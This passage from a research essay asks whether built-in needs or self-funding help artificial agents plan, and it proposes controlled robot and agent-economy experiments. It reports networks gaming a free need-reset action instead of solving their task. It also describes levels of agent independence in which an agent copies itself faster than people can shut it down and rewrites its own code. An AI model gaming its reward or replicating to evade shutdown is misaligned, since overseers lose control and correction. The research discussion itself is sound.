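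This result does not show that having needs helps, because the benefit came from rewarding useful intermediate steps, which an engineer can do without giving the network a need. Metoyer also trained networks whose needs never grew back, so that satisfying one brought the full reward only once. These networks first solved the puzzle after a median of about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 for networks whose needs returned, and the difference was not statistically significant. The needs also had nothing to do with survival, since an unmet need never ended a run.

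Designers can also build knowledge of the solution into a need. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, compared hand-designed needs with needs that a search program had selected on two other puzzles. On a new puzzle with several doors, the hand-designed version succeeded in all 20 runs and the selected version in 4. But apart from its reward for new views, the hand-designed version rewarded only picking up a key and opening the locked door, the events that matter in that puzzle. On a puzzle where it rewarded picking up any object and opening any door, its average success rate during training was 7 percent, against 35 percent for the selected needs. The two versions differed in other ways too, so built-in knowledge may not explain the whole gap. In the matched experiment, a charger that happened to mark the way to the goal would also build in such knowledge, so no charger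 should stand there.

A need can also make learning worse. When Metoyer added an action that reset all the needs with no penalty, only 2 of 80 networks learned the key-and-door puzzle, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. The networks kept their needs low but rarely opened the door, even though solving the puzzle would have earned more points in all 200 layouts Metoyer checked. Subtracting 0.1 points for each reset restored success in all 20 runs. If the battery robots had a shortcut like this and the caretakers did not, differences between them would reflect the shortcut more than self-maintenance.

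A harsher world could mislead in the other direction, by making self-maintenance seem more important than it is. A robot that can go blind might learn to plan because its mistakes have worse consequences, and a caretaker facing equally serious mistakes might learn the same. The replayed handicaps in the fourth step deal with part of this problem. Metoyer's second study also sets a good example of procedure, because Metoyer published the tests and the rules for judging them before running the search, and trained 20 networks for each condition.

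Neither robot makes its own parts, so even a well-controlled result would concern only bodily regulation and survival behaviour, and would not test whether agency requires self-production. *Substrate-Coupled Artificial Life* (2026) notes that no virtual system has yet combined autopoiesis, agency and open-ended adaptation, and argues that researchers have neglected the causal role of the computer that runs such a system. Testing self-production may therefore require physical machines or synthetic cells.

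### Hunger, curiosity and effort

*AGI Needs Hunger* holds that machines will need artificial hunger for real agency, self-directed learning and consciousness, and presents this thesis as a source of falsifiable predictions about future AI systems. It does not claim that planning requires hunger, and it grants that current systems already plan impressively but argues that they lack motivation. A finding that caretakers planned as deeply as battery robots would therefore not refute the thesis.

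The matched experiment could test self-directed learning more directly than the other items. Experimenters could give both groups unrewarded free time in a new building and later set them jobs there. If the thesis is right, battery robots should use the free time to learn things that turn out to be useful, and caretakers should not. If both groups explored equally well, that would count against the thesis, though a defender might say that a simulated battery is too weak a form of hunger.

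*Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* likewise proposes that homeostasis could lead an agent to acquire a world model and explore actively. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, gives that role to curiosity instead, and proposes to build agents that develop by seeking whatever they are currently learning fastest, within limits on their physical and computing resources. Adding a third group of robots, with unlimited power and a reward for learning progress, would test the two ideas against each other. If the curious robots planned best, a survival need would look like one useful motive among several.

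Two groups might also plan equally far ahead while one worked much harder to regulate itself. In *When Regulation Has Memory*, Ziegler (2026) measured this effort in a simulated controller that regulates its own uncertainty toward a target. Ziegler gradually raised the target from 0.15 to 0.45, then lowered it again without resetting the controller. The strength of correction at the same target differed between the rise and the fall, so it depended on the controller's history as well as the current target.

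In 30 simulated comparisons with matched random disturbances, controllers that steadied themselves before each disturbance generally needed less correction than those that reacted afterwards, although both ended up in similar states. Ziegler uses "regulation-first" for controllers that act before the disturbance within each step of the simulation. The term does not imply that regulation must develop before planning, and the study did not measure planning.

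The measure would still be useful in the matched experiment. If battery robots and caretakers reached the same planning depth but the battery robots needed fewer corrections to stay on course, that would be evidence for facilitation that could not be found in planning scores alone.

### Agents that pay their own way

Outside the laboratory, the most relevant evidence would come from AI agents that earn the money to run themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first level, a sponsor pays for everything. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but depends on a single host. At the third, it copies itself to new hosts faster than others can shut the copies down. At the fourth, it also revises its own code and strategy as conditions change.

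An agent breaks even when its expected revenue covers the cost of running the model, using tools, renting computers, making payments and repeating failed work. Revenue alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent can support itself. One agent that Qu and colleagues mention published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would be a loss if the posts cost $250 to produce. In April 2026 they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions, and few tests that measured both income and costs.

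Only self-funding agents that manage money well stay in business long enough to be studied, so finding one that plans well would prove little. A fair experiment would randomly assign many copies of the same agent to two equal groups. One group would have to live on what it earned. The other would see the same accounts and have the same income target, but would know that a sponsor would cover any shortfall. Researchers would test both groups on long jobs unrelated to their finances, such as reorganizing a large body of code, and would count the agents that went bankrupt as well as the survivors. If the self-funding agents did better, that would support the facilitation reading but not the developmental one, since both groups would have learned to plan before the experiment.

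A simulated economy is a safer place to start, because Qu and colleagues warn that the more independent agents would be hard to shut down. *EcoGym* (2026) includes a freelancing simulation in which a run ends early if the agent's money or energy reaches zero or its stress reaches a maximum. Experimenters could remove the energy and stress limits for half the agents and leave the work unchanged. They should then compare income or plan quality rather than the simulation's combined score, which also rewards high energy and low stress and so would favour agents that maintain themselves even if they worked no better.

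Paying for repairs is also different from making them. A self-funding agent that rents a processor still relies on technicians to replace it, so its closure index might hardly rise. Researchers could test for a stronger form of self-maintenance by applying the fifth step of the closure procedure and damaging part of the agent's code, memory or hardware without warning. An agent that noticed the fault, rebuilt the part and went on working would have done something that current accounts of self-maintenance require and that having enough money does not demonstrate.
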